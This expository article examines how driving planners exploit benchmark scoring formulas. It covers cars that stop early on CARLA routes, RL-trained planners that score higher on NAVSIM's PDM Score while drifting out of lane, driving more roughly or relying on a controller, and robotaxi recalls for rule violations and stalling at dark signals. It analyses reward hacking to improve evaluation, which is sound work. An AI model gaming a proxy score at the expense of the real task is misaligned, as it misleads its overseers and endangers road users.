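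Most people would agree that an unfinished trip is better than one that injures a pedestrian, so the ranking in the first example is reasonable. The trouble comes on long routes, where a car with a steady rate of infractions can raise its score by planning to give up. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when this happens. If the infraction factor shrinks by a factor I per kilometre on average, a car that completes a share x of a route of L kilometres can expect to score about

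100 · x · I^(xL)

Each extra kilometre adds to x but multiplies the whole score by I. The score peaks after −1 / ln I kilometres, however long the route is. The researchers estimated I at 0.43 for their own car, so on a route of about 10 km it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km. Driving the whole route scores highest only if I is above 0.907, which corresponds to hitting a pedestrian less than once every 7 km.

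The competition entrants then programmed their car to stop for good after 1.5 km. On the public validation routes, this cut the share of the route completed from 69% to 11% and raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better. The entrants found this loophole themselves, without an optimiser, and reported it openly. They also argue that all the good entries on the leaderboard must have stopped early in some way, since none completed more than 18.1% of the test routes. Cars that got stuck would produce the same figure, so this is weaker evidence than the arithmetic.

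Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying the completed share by I itself, the average factor per kilometre, so that the score rises in proportion to distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports this normalised score for its long routes. The organisers did change the official formula, but in another way. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the infraction factor in version 2.1 of the leaderboard is

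1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

with a coefficient of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. With a steady rate of infractions, the score now always rises with distance, though sometimes only slightly. If the coefficients would add up to 9 over a full route, a car that stops halfway scores 50 / 5.5 = 9.1 and one that finishes scores 100 / 10 = 10.

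Under the new formula, one pedestrian collision still halves the score, so parking at 60% of the route still scores higher than finishing with a collision. The new formula also weakens the penalty for later collisions. Suppose a car has hit one pedestrian and is halfway along the route, with a score of 25. If it finishes the route but hits a second pedestrian, the old formula gives 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the car gains nothing by continuing. The new one gives 100 / 3 = 33, so removing the reward for parking has made it worthwhile to keep driving even if the car hits a second pedestrian.

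### What the PDM Score counts

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. In each scene, a planner receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simplified model of the car along that path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The resulting motion gets a PDM Score between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

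- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without an at-fault collision, 0.5 if the car hits a static object and 0 if it causes any other collision.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) measures progress along the route from 0 to 1, relative to a reference planner.
- TTC is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above a threshold, and otherwise 0.
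- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within fixed limits, and otherwise 0.

The first two terms are gates. If either is 0, the scene scores 0, so within a scene they work like top-ranked rules, and no amount of progress can make up for leaving the road. But researchers report the average over thousands of scenes, where the gates work like penalty weights because more progress in some scenes can offset a failure in another. For example, a plan that passes every check with a progress of 0.8 scores 0.917. If a change in training causes one such plan to end in a collision, the total across scenes falls by 0.917, which 0.1 more progress in each of 22 other scenes would offset.

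NAVSIM calculates driving-direction compliance but gives it a weight of zero in the PDM Score, so driving on the correct side of the road earns no credit. The formula also has no term for traffic lights, lane keeping, speed limits, stop signs or giving way. It counts only at-fault collisions, regardless of how much harm other collisions cause. The score covers only four seconds, so a plan isn't penalized for leaving the car in a bad position at the end.

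### The extended score and the exemption for human breaches

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues filled some of these gaps in 2025 with the extended score, EPDMS, in the second version of NAVSIM. It adds two gates, for driving direction and traffic lights. A car passes the direction check if it travels less than 2 metres against the traffic within any one second, gets half marks for 2 to 6 metres, and fails beyond that. EPDMS also checks lane keeping, which a car fails if it stays more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds outside a junction. Two more comfort checks compare the planned motion with the car's recent motion and with its next plan.

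More rules bring more false alarms. A driver who crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a delivery van fails the direction check, and a map error can make lawful driving look unlawful. The extended score therefore doesn't penalise the planner for failing a check that the recorded human driver also failed in the same scene.

Excusing a planner when the human driver broke the same rule is a simple way to handle the blocked-lane example, where the absolute ban failed. Nobody has to define a blocked lane, because the human's behaviour is taken as evidence that the scene called for an exception. The exemption is needed because the coded rules can't tell a justified breach from an unjustified one, but it relies on the human having had a good reason, and some don't. If the recorded driver ran a red light out of impatience, a planner that runs the same light isn't penalised for it.

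The exemption is also cruder than the judgement it replaces. It cancels the whole penalty, so if the human spent two seconds in the oncoming lane to get past a van, a planner that stays there for all four seconds loses no points on that check. It covers only the exceptions the human used, so a planner that passes the van safely is still penalised if the human waited behind it for no good reason. A car on the road has no recording of what a human would have done next, so a planner trained on this score has to predict from its sensor data when a breach will go unpenalised.

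### From test to reward

*ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the PDM Score directly as a reward. Its system combines a vision-language model, which interprets the camera image, with a planner that turns random noise into a path over several steps. The planner first learned to imitate recorded drivers. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it generated a group of paths for each scene, NAVSIM scored each one, and the algorithm made the paths with above-average scores more likely. A regularisation term in the training objective kept the planner close to its earlier, imitative version.

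In the researchers' tests, this stage raised the average score from 0.868 to 0.896. Most of the improvement came from the agent leaving the road less often, which raised drivable-area compliance from 0.951 to 0.978. Progress rose from 0.811 to 0.835, and the collision term hardly changed, going from 0.983 to 0.982.

Other systems use the score to choose between paths. In *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one network proposes 64 paths and another predicts how each would score on the components of the PDM Score. The system combines these predictions using the official formula and drives the path with the highest result. The researchers warn that training the first network simply to maximise the predicted score could lead it to exploit the second network's errors, so they limit how much each round of training can change the first network.

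Aiming for a high score can also bring a planner close to failure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, trained a network to generate a path that matches a requested score. They found that high-scoring paths tend to lie at the edge of the hard limits, because a car can often keep gaining progress until it is about to break one. A small error by the network can then produce a path that breaks a limit. Requesting higher scores made the overall results worse until they gave the network moment-by-moment information about the limits and added noise to the progress values in training.

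Planners now score about as high as the recorded human drivers on NAVSIM's main test set. The human drivers get 0.946, while CLOVER reports 0.945, *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.941, and TOAD reaches 0.949. If the score measures everything that matters, planners are now about as good as people at choosing the next four seconds of driving. Otherwise, they may only have become good at the parts of driving that the score includes.

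### Wrong-way drives with the same score

Zhu and colleagues tested both possibilities in September 2026. In their first experiment, which involved no training, they took paths that followed the centre of the route and shifted each one sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing its speed, so that some ended up in the oncoming lane. They kept only the pairs in which both versions passed the collision and road-surface gates, made nearly equal progress and had identical time-to-collision and comfort results, which left 42 pairs from 37 scenes.

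The shifted cars travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, yet their average score differed from that of the lawful cars by 0.00002. If direction had been a gate, as it is in the extended score, they would have scored about 0.80 lower. The scores were nearly equal because the formula gives direction a weight of zero and, as the experiment shows, none of the other terms makes up for the omission. A car in the oncoming lane is still on the road surface, and its time-to-collision is also acceptable if no traffic is coming.

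To test whether trained planners use the loophole in the formula, the researchers also compared published planners before and after optimisation, without retraining them. The table shows results for the smaller version of ReCogDrive, with 2 billion parameters, and NoRD, another planner trained by reinforcement learning on the PDM Score. Higher is better except in the last two rows.

| | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
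|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Score | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Extended score | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Gap between planned and driven path (metres) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

ReCogDrive-2B improved on its target but got worse at both rules the target leaves out. The share of scenes in which it failed the lane-keeping check rose from 14% to about 20%. Its paths also became much less smooth, as measured by heading jitter, which adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next. The larger ReCogDrive model changed in the same way but by less. The extended score still rose for both models because they left the road less often, which outweighed the losses, but the 2B model's gain was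 less than half its gain on the original score.

NoRD's reward had the same omission, yet NoRD improved on nearly everything, including driving direction. This is important evidence that a planner doesn't always get worse at what its reward omits. One possible reason is that NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which would rule out many strange manoeuvres. Another is that it started from a much lower level, so training could still fix mistakes that both lowered the score and broke unscored rules. After training, its direction compliance was still slightly below ReCogDrive-2B's. Zhu and colleagues mention both explanations but didn't test either by training NoRD without its fixed set of paths.

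NoRD's results also show that a progress score can rise without faster travel. Its progress score rose by 0.091, yet its planned paths became slower and 0.66 metres shorter on average. A plan that fails a gate gets zero for progress, and NoRD passed the gates in 92% of scenes after training, up from 82%. Progress was unchanged among the plans that passed, so the score rose because more plans passed.

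### Adding direction to the objective

The obvious remedy is to add the missing rule to the objective. TOAD gives some evidence on this because it optimises while driving, without changing the network's weights. It samples 64 paths, keeps the 8 best by predicted score, samples new paths similar to those, and repeats this for several rounds.

On a set of difficult scenes, the path with the highest predicted PDM Score gained 0.008 on the real score after one round, but its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91 and its extended score fell from 0.809 to 0.795. TOAD instead drives the average of the best paths, and only if that average has a higher predicted score than the original plan. Its search also penalizes discomfort and moving far from the original plan. After ten rounds, direction compliance was 0.931 for the path TOAD would drive and 0.906 for the path with the highest predicted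 score, so these safeguards prevented much of the decline.

With the version of TOAD whose objective includes direction, the search raised compliance from 0.9933 to 0.9944 in recorded scenes and from 0.9369 to 0.9388 in synthetic ones. This suggests that including a rule in the objective keeps the search from reducing compliance with it. However, the two versions also use different networks and different weights for the other terms, so these may explain some of the difference. The increases are tiny, but the recorded scenes left little room for improvement, and the main finding is that compliance no longer fell.

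### A comfort limit that almost nobody reaches

Including a behaviour in the score does little if the threshold is too lenient. Comfort accounts for 2 of the 12 points in the weighted average, but in 291,504 tests of various planners on NAVSIM's main test set, the comfort check failed only 410 times, or 0.14%. Comfort therefore adds about 0.17 to the score of almost every plan that passes the gates. One of the six comfort limits can never be broken, because the simplified car model always outputs a sideways acceleration of zero.

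The score doesn't distinguish a smooth ride from a rough one if both stay within the limits. DiffusionDrive v2, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, chooses from 800 candidate paths. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, candidates tied for the highest PDM Score, with an average of 147 per tie. The tied paths ranged from nearly straight to heavily zigzagging.

A stricter threshold would fix only part of this, because NAVSIM scores the motion after a simulated controller has followed the plan. The controller can't follow every sharp wiggle, so the car moves more smoothly than planned. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's paths, they removed at least 70% of the heading jitter, and the average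 score changed by less than 0.01.

Plan-R1, a planner for the nuPlan simulator, shows a milder version of the same problem alongside real improvements. Its reward is similar to nuPlan's own score, which includes speed limits. With traffic that didn't react to the car, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.855 to 0.889, and the car left the road less often and kept to speed limits more reliably. The highest jerk (how suddenly the car speeds up or slows down) in a typical drive rose by 18%, while the pass rate for comfort didn't measurably change. Many passengers would accept the higher jerk in return for the improvements, but they couldn't learn about it from the score alone.

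### Gains that depend on the controller

Because a controller can smooth out the wiggles, Zhu and colleagues also tested a different way of carrying out the plans. They used 288 scenes, selected because another planner had failed in similar ones. Each planner drove for four seconds, making a new plan every half-second. In one condition, a simulated controller followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the position planned for half a second later. Everything else was the same. The table shows the average PDM Score before and after optimisation.

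| | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Optimisation improved three of the five planners when they ran with a controller, but seriously harmed them when they ran without one. One of them, Qwen-Drive, is a vision-language driving model whose reward resembles the PDM Score, with an extra term for staying near the human's path. With a controller, it left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after. With playback instead of a controller, it left the road in 26 scenes before training and 111 after.

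The damage seems to come from repeated planning. When the researchers held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for all four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005. When it made a new plan every half-second, the trained planner kept raising its speed. In an earlier playback run, 83% of its plans included slowing down after the first half-second, but by then a new plan had replaced the old one, usually with a higher speed. In one scene the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road at a junction. With the controller, these upward revisions were about a quarter as large.

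These results don't show that the trained planners would be dangerous in a real car. Real cars have controllers and can't jump to a planned position, so the controller condition is more realistic in that respect. The researchers say that a planner and a controller working well together isn't a fault in the benchmark. They also haven't shown that training taught the planners to rely on the controller, although that would fit the results. The traffic in these tests couldn't react, and the scenes were unusually hard. A reasonable reading is that a gain on the PDM Score applies to a planner paired with a particular controller, and that a company can't assume the gain will carry over to a car with a different controller.

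The official test for the second version of NAVSIM gave a less dramatic result that may matter more in practice. It scores a planner in recorded scenes, then again in synthetic scenes that start from slightly different positions, as if the car had driven differently. On the 450 recorded scenes, training had raised the PDM Scores of the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive by 0.06 to 0.11. In the full two-stage test with the extended score, their scores changed by at most 0.01, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The three models still left the road less often after training, but they failed the check for consistency between successive plans far more often. ReCogDrive-2B's pass rate on that check in the recorded scenes fell from 76% to 33%. NoRD's overall score improved clearly, from 0.178 to 0.257, but remained below ReCogDrive-2B's score before reinforcement learning (0.278).

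### Choosing a reward and reading a leaderboard

A designer who wants to train on a benchmark score can look for its gaps before training starts. The 42 pairs are a good model because they required only a simulator and a map. She can take a lawful drive, change one thing that matters, such as its side of the road or its response to a red light, and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, training may erode that behaviour, particularly once it has fixed the planner's simpler mistakes. She can also apply the change to the plan and to the simulated motion separately, since the controller can hide the difference between them.

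A designer who closes a gap by making driving direction a gate must also handle blocked lanes, either by writing an exception herself or by taking one from what a recorded driver did. She also loses direction compliance as an independent check, which was useful to Zhu and colleagues because nobody had trained ReCogDrive on it. If she puts every known measure into the reward, she has none left to detect the next gap, so it makes sense to reserve a few for testing. These could include continuous quantities such as peak jerk, and the tests could also use a second controller.

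Small differences at the top of a leaderboard mean very little. A planner would gain 0.004, the gap between CLOVER and DriveVLA-M0, by making 0.1 more progress in one scene out of ten. On CARLA's leaderboard, Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the scores of identical entries could differ by more than 1 point, when only 1.3 points separated their entry from the leader.

Models with the same score can still differ greatly. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive both have a PDM Score of 0.905, but Qwen-Drive fails the lane-keeping check in 15% of scenes, compared with 20% for ReCogDrive-2B, and its heading jitter is a third as high. With playback instead of a controller, Qwen-Drive scores lower than ReCogDrive-2B.

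## Rule-following and safety on public roads

Researchers can trace a wrong-way drive on a benchmark to a missing term because the reward formula is public. On public roads, outsiders usually see only what the car does. If a robotaxi drives past a stop sign, its cameras may have missed the sign, its map may be out of date, an engineer may have chosen a setting that allows it, or the software may have recognised the rule but given another goal priority. Only the last two causes involve the car's objective, and they are reward hacking only if training raised a proxy score while making the driving worse.

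Companies have released some details of how they train driving models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a separate layer in the car that checks the planned path. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's researchers reward a model for staying close to a human driver's path, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly. Neither publication gives the full objective of a car in passenger service. Recall reports are often more informative because manufacturers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, what went wrong.

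### Tesla's rolling stops

In 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software had an option designed to let them roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) instead of making the legally required stop. The software was a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. The option worked only if the driver had switched it on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the software detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the option and removed it with a software update.

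The conditions amount to a written exception to the stop-sign rule, like one a designer might write for a blocked lane, but the law has no exception for an empty junction. The immediate danger was probably small, since a car at 5.6 mph that starts braking after half a second, at 8 metres per second squared, stops in less than 2 metres. But the exception relied on the software noticing everyone at the junction, and one purpose of a full stop is to give drivers time to see someone they missed.

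NHTSA opened a broader investigation of Full Self-Driving in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving against traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. They don't establish on their own why the software broke the rules. If a car misread a red light as green, a larger penalty for running red lights wouldn't have helped. Each case also involved a human supervisor who didn't prevent the violation.

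### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and drive past to get out of its way.

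These features already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified the car as obstructing a bus in situations where the car should have stayed where it was.

In rulebook terms, the rule to stay stopped for the bus conflicted with the rule not to obstruct it. If the software rarely classifies a waiting car as obstructing the bus, the order of the two rules rarely matters, and a wrong order can go unnoticed for years. A change to the prediction model, even an improvement, can then expose the error. Engineers who tested each rule separately would probably miss it. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer puts avoiding obstruction above staying stopped, but it is unclear from the recall report whether the original priority came from a weight, a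 ranking or training.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

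The fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. At least one violation after the update seems to have had another cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, describes a car that drove on in January 2026 after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The number of violations therefore can't establish whether the original fault remains.

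### Closed lanes and hand signals

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents in five weeks that preceded Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026. In Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs six times without recognising them. On 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the report, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone.

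The "and/or" may reflect how closely the two causes are linked. For example, a planner that compares expected penalties might set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 100 points. The car is next to a swerving lorry, and staying there has an expected penalty of 15 points. If the software estimates a 10% chance that the neighbouring lane is closed, moving over has an expected penalty of 10, so the car moves. Better recognition would fix this by raising that estimate to 90%. Doubling the penalty would also fix it, by raising the expected penalty for moving to 20.

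A larger penalty has a drawback, though. At 1,000 points, the car would stay beside the lorry even if the software estimated only a 2% chance that the lane was closed, and a stray cone could be enough to produce that estimate. Waymo says it improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. The updated cars also slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which reduces the danger when the software is unsure.

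Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the remedy didn't stop three of its cars from entering another closed zone in November, shortly before California's freeway ban. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026), and pointed out that these had involved no collisions or injuries.

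The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring. The recall report and the DMV's statement together describe 16 cars entering closed zones. Even if each entry had a 17% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that all 16 cars would avoid one. This record is therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would accept around people working on foot.

Waymo has to show that its cars can respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones before the DMV lifts the ban, according to CBS News. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

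On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view.

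The reports don't describe the code, but a small difference in wording could produce such an error. If a passing van hides the officer, the rule "stop while an officer is signalling you to stop" no longer applies, but "stay stopped until an officer waves you on" still does. Temporal logic can express the "until" rule, much as the motorway distance rule takes recent cut-ins into account.

### Cars stalled at dark signals

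Too much caution can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the street. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo said its cars are designed to do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

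Head Topics reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that an emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures are less certain than those in the recall reports.

A reward function that scores one car at a time could easily miss the delays that build up when many cars ask remote workers for help. Each request may prevent a crash and, when few other cars are asking, delays the car by only a few seconds. But if 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer, they can handle 40 requests a minute. With 60 requests a minute, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Because the harm from each request depends on how many other cars are asking, a simulator can measure it only by including the whole fleet and its remote staff.

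### What the crash records show

Despite these failures, the best independent evidence suggests that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. The analysis compares about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years.

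The hard part was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes that involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

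Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). They had 64 crashes in total, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same mileage. Because 64 is a small enough count for chance to matter, the true reduction is probably between about 60% and 76%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

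The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also separates crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the worry that a cautious, law-abiding car will be hit from behind more often.

Waymo's own figures, which use its own human benchmark, show a similar pattern for crashes with any reported injury. Waymo counts 10 crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 predicted by the benchmark, and 5 crashes with pedestrians, compared with 66. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 57 compared with 102, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

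The IIHS comparison probably favours human drivers in one respect. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but could count only the human crashes that people did report. The study doesn't cover other companies, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. Fifty million miles is also too few to measure fatal crashes, since American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

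The study's biggest limitation is that its data end in 2024, before the software release that caused the school-bus problem and before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). It therefore can't show how safe the later software is around school buses or construction zones. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) provides some more recent evidence. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

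### How a fleet can crash less and still break rules

Most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where software has large advantages over human drivers. It can keep a safe distance all day, without the risks of drinking, dozing off or looking at a phone. The violations in the recalls happen in rarer situations, so they have little effect on the average crash rate.

A hypothetical fleet shows how little dangerous rule violations can change a crash rate. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 41 crashes at the IIHS rate, while the fleet has 13. If a software fault then made the fleet illegally pass 100 stopped school buses, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a child each time, the expected number of crashes would rise by 0.1. The fleet's crash rate would still be about 68% below the human rate, and the change would be too small to detect statistically. Yet each pass would expose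 a child to a risk that a driver could have avoided by waiting a few seconds.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. The public reports don't include these rates, so the violation counts don't show that Waymo's cars break the law more often than people do.

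Violations are still valuable evidence, partly because they appear sooner than crashes. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault while investigating a rise in illegal passes, and the company began updating its cars without waiting for a collision. Reward designers use near misses as surrogates for crashes in the same way. Violations also show when cars share a mistake. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in one day because they had the same software.

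A car can also endanger its passengers without obviously breaking a traffic rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that slowed down but might not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane. That response was wrong, but violation scores for speeding and running red lights would both stay at zero.

### The careful and competent driver

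British law sets a general standard for self-driving vehicles as well as specific rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it doesn't demand perfect compliance. For safety, ministers must write a statement of principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

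The government collected evidence on what the statement should contain between June and September 2025, and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

This comparison is stricter than the one IIHS made, because the average American driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles would match that of careful and competent drivers only if they crash about 68% less than average. They might, but no police database records which drivers were careful and competent, so a researcher would have to define the group before measuring its crash rate. A definition that excluded everyone who had crashed would make the rate zero, and no car could meet that standard.

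The standard is even harder to apply to a single drive. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. NHTSA reports that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Head Topics gives the car's speed as about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, so a reward based on the speed limit would not have penalized the car.

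Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. It also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver's would have had.

This is a sensible way to turn "competent" into a number, but it mostly measures how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly. With a half-second reaction and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 3.5 metres from 10 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place.

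A designer could write a rule for this, such as slowing to 10 mph beside any parked vehicle that might hide a child. On most streets, the car would then crawl past every parked van, which few people would call competent driving. She could limit the rule to schools at drop-off time, but then it wouldn't cover a playground or an ice-cream van. She could keep adding situations, but the legal standard also applies to ones nobody has thought of.

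She could instead estimate the chance that a child is hidden behind each vehicle and weigh the expected harm against the delay. Other children and a crossing guard would then slow the car without a special rule. But she would need a good estimate of a rare event and a weight that sets how much risk to a child is acceptable to save a second. She could also set that weight by asking people to judge simulated drives, as Helou and colleagues did. Their answers would show what people find reasonable, though viewers might underestimate the danger of a hidden child as a driver would.
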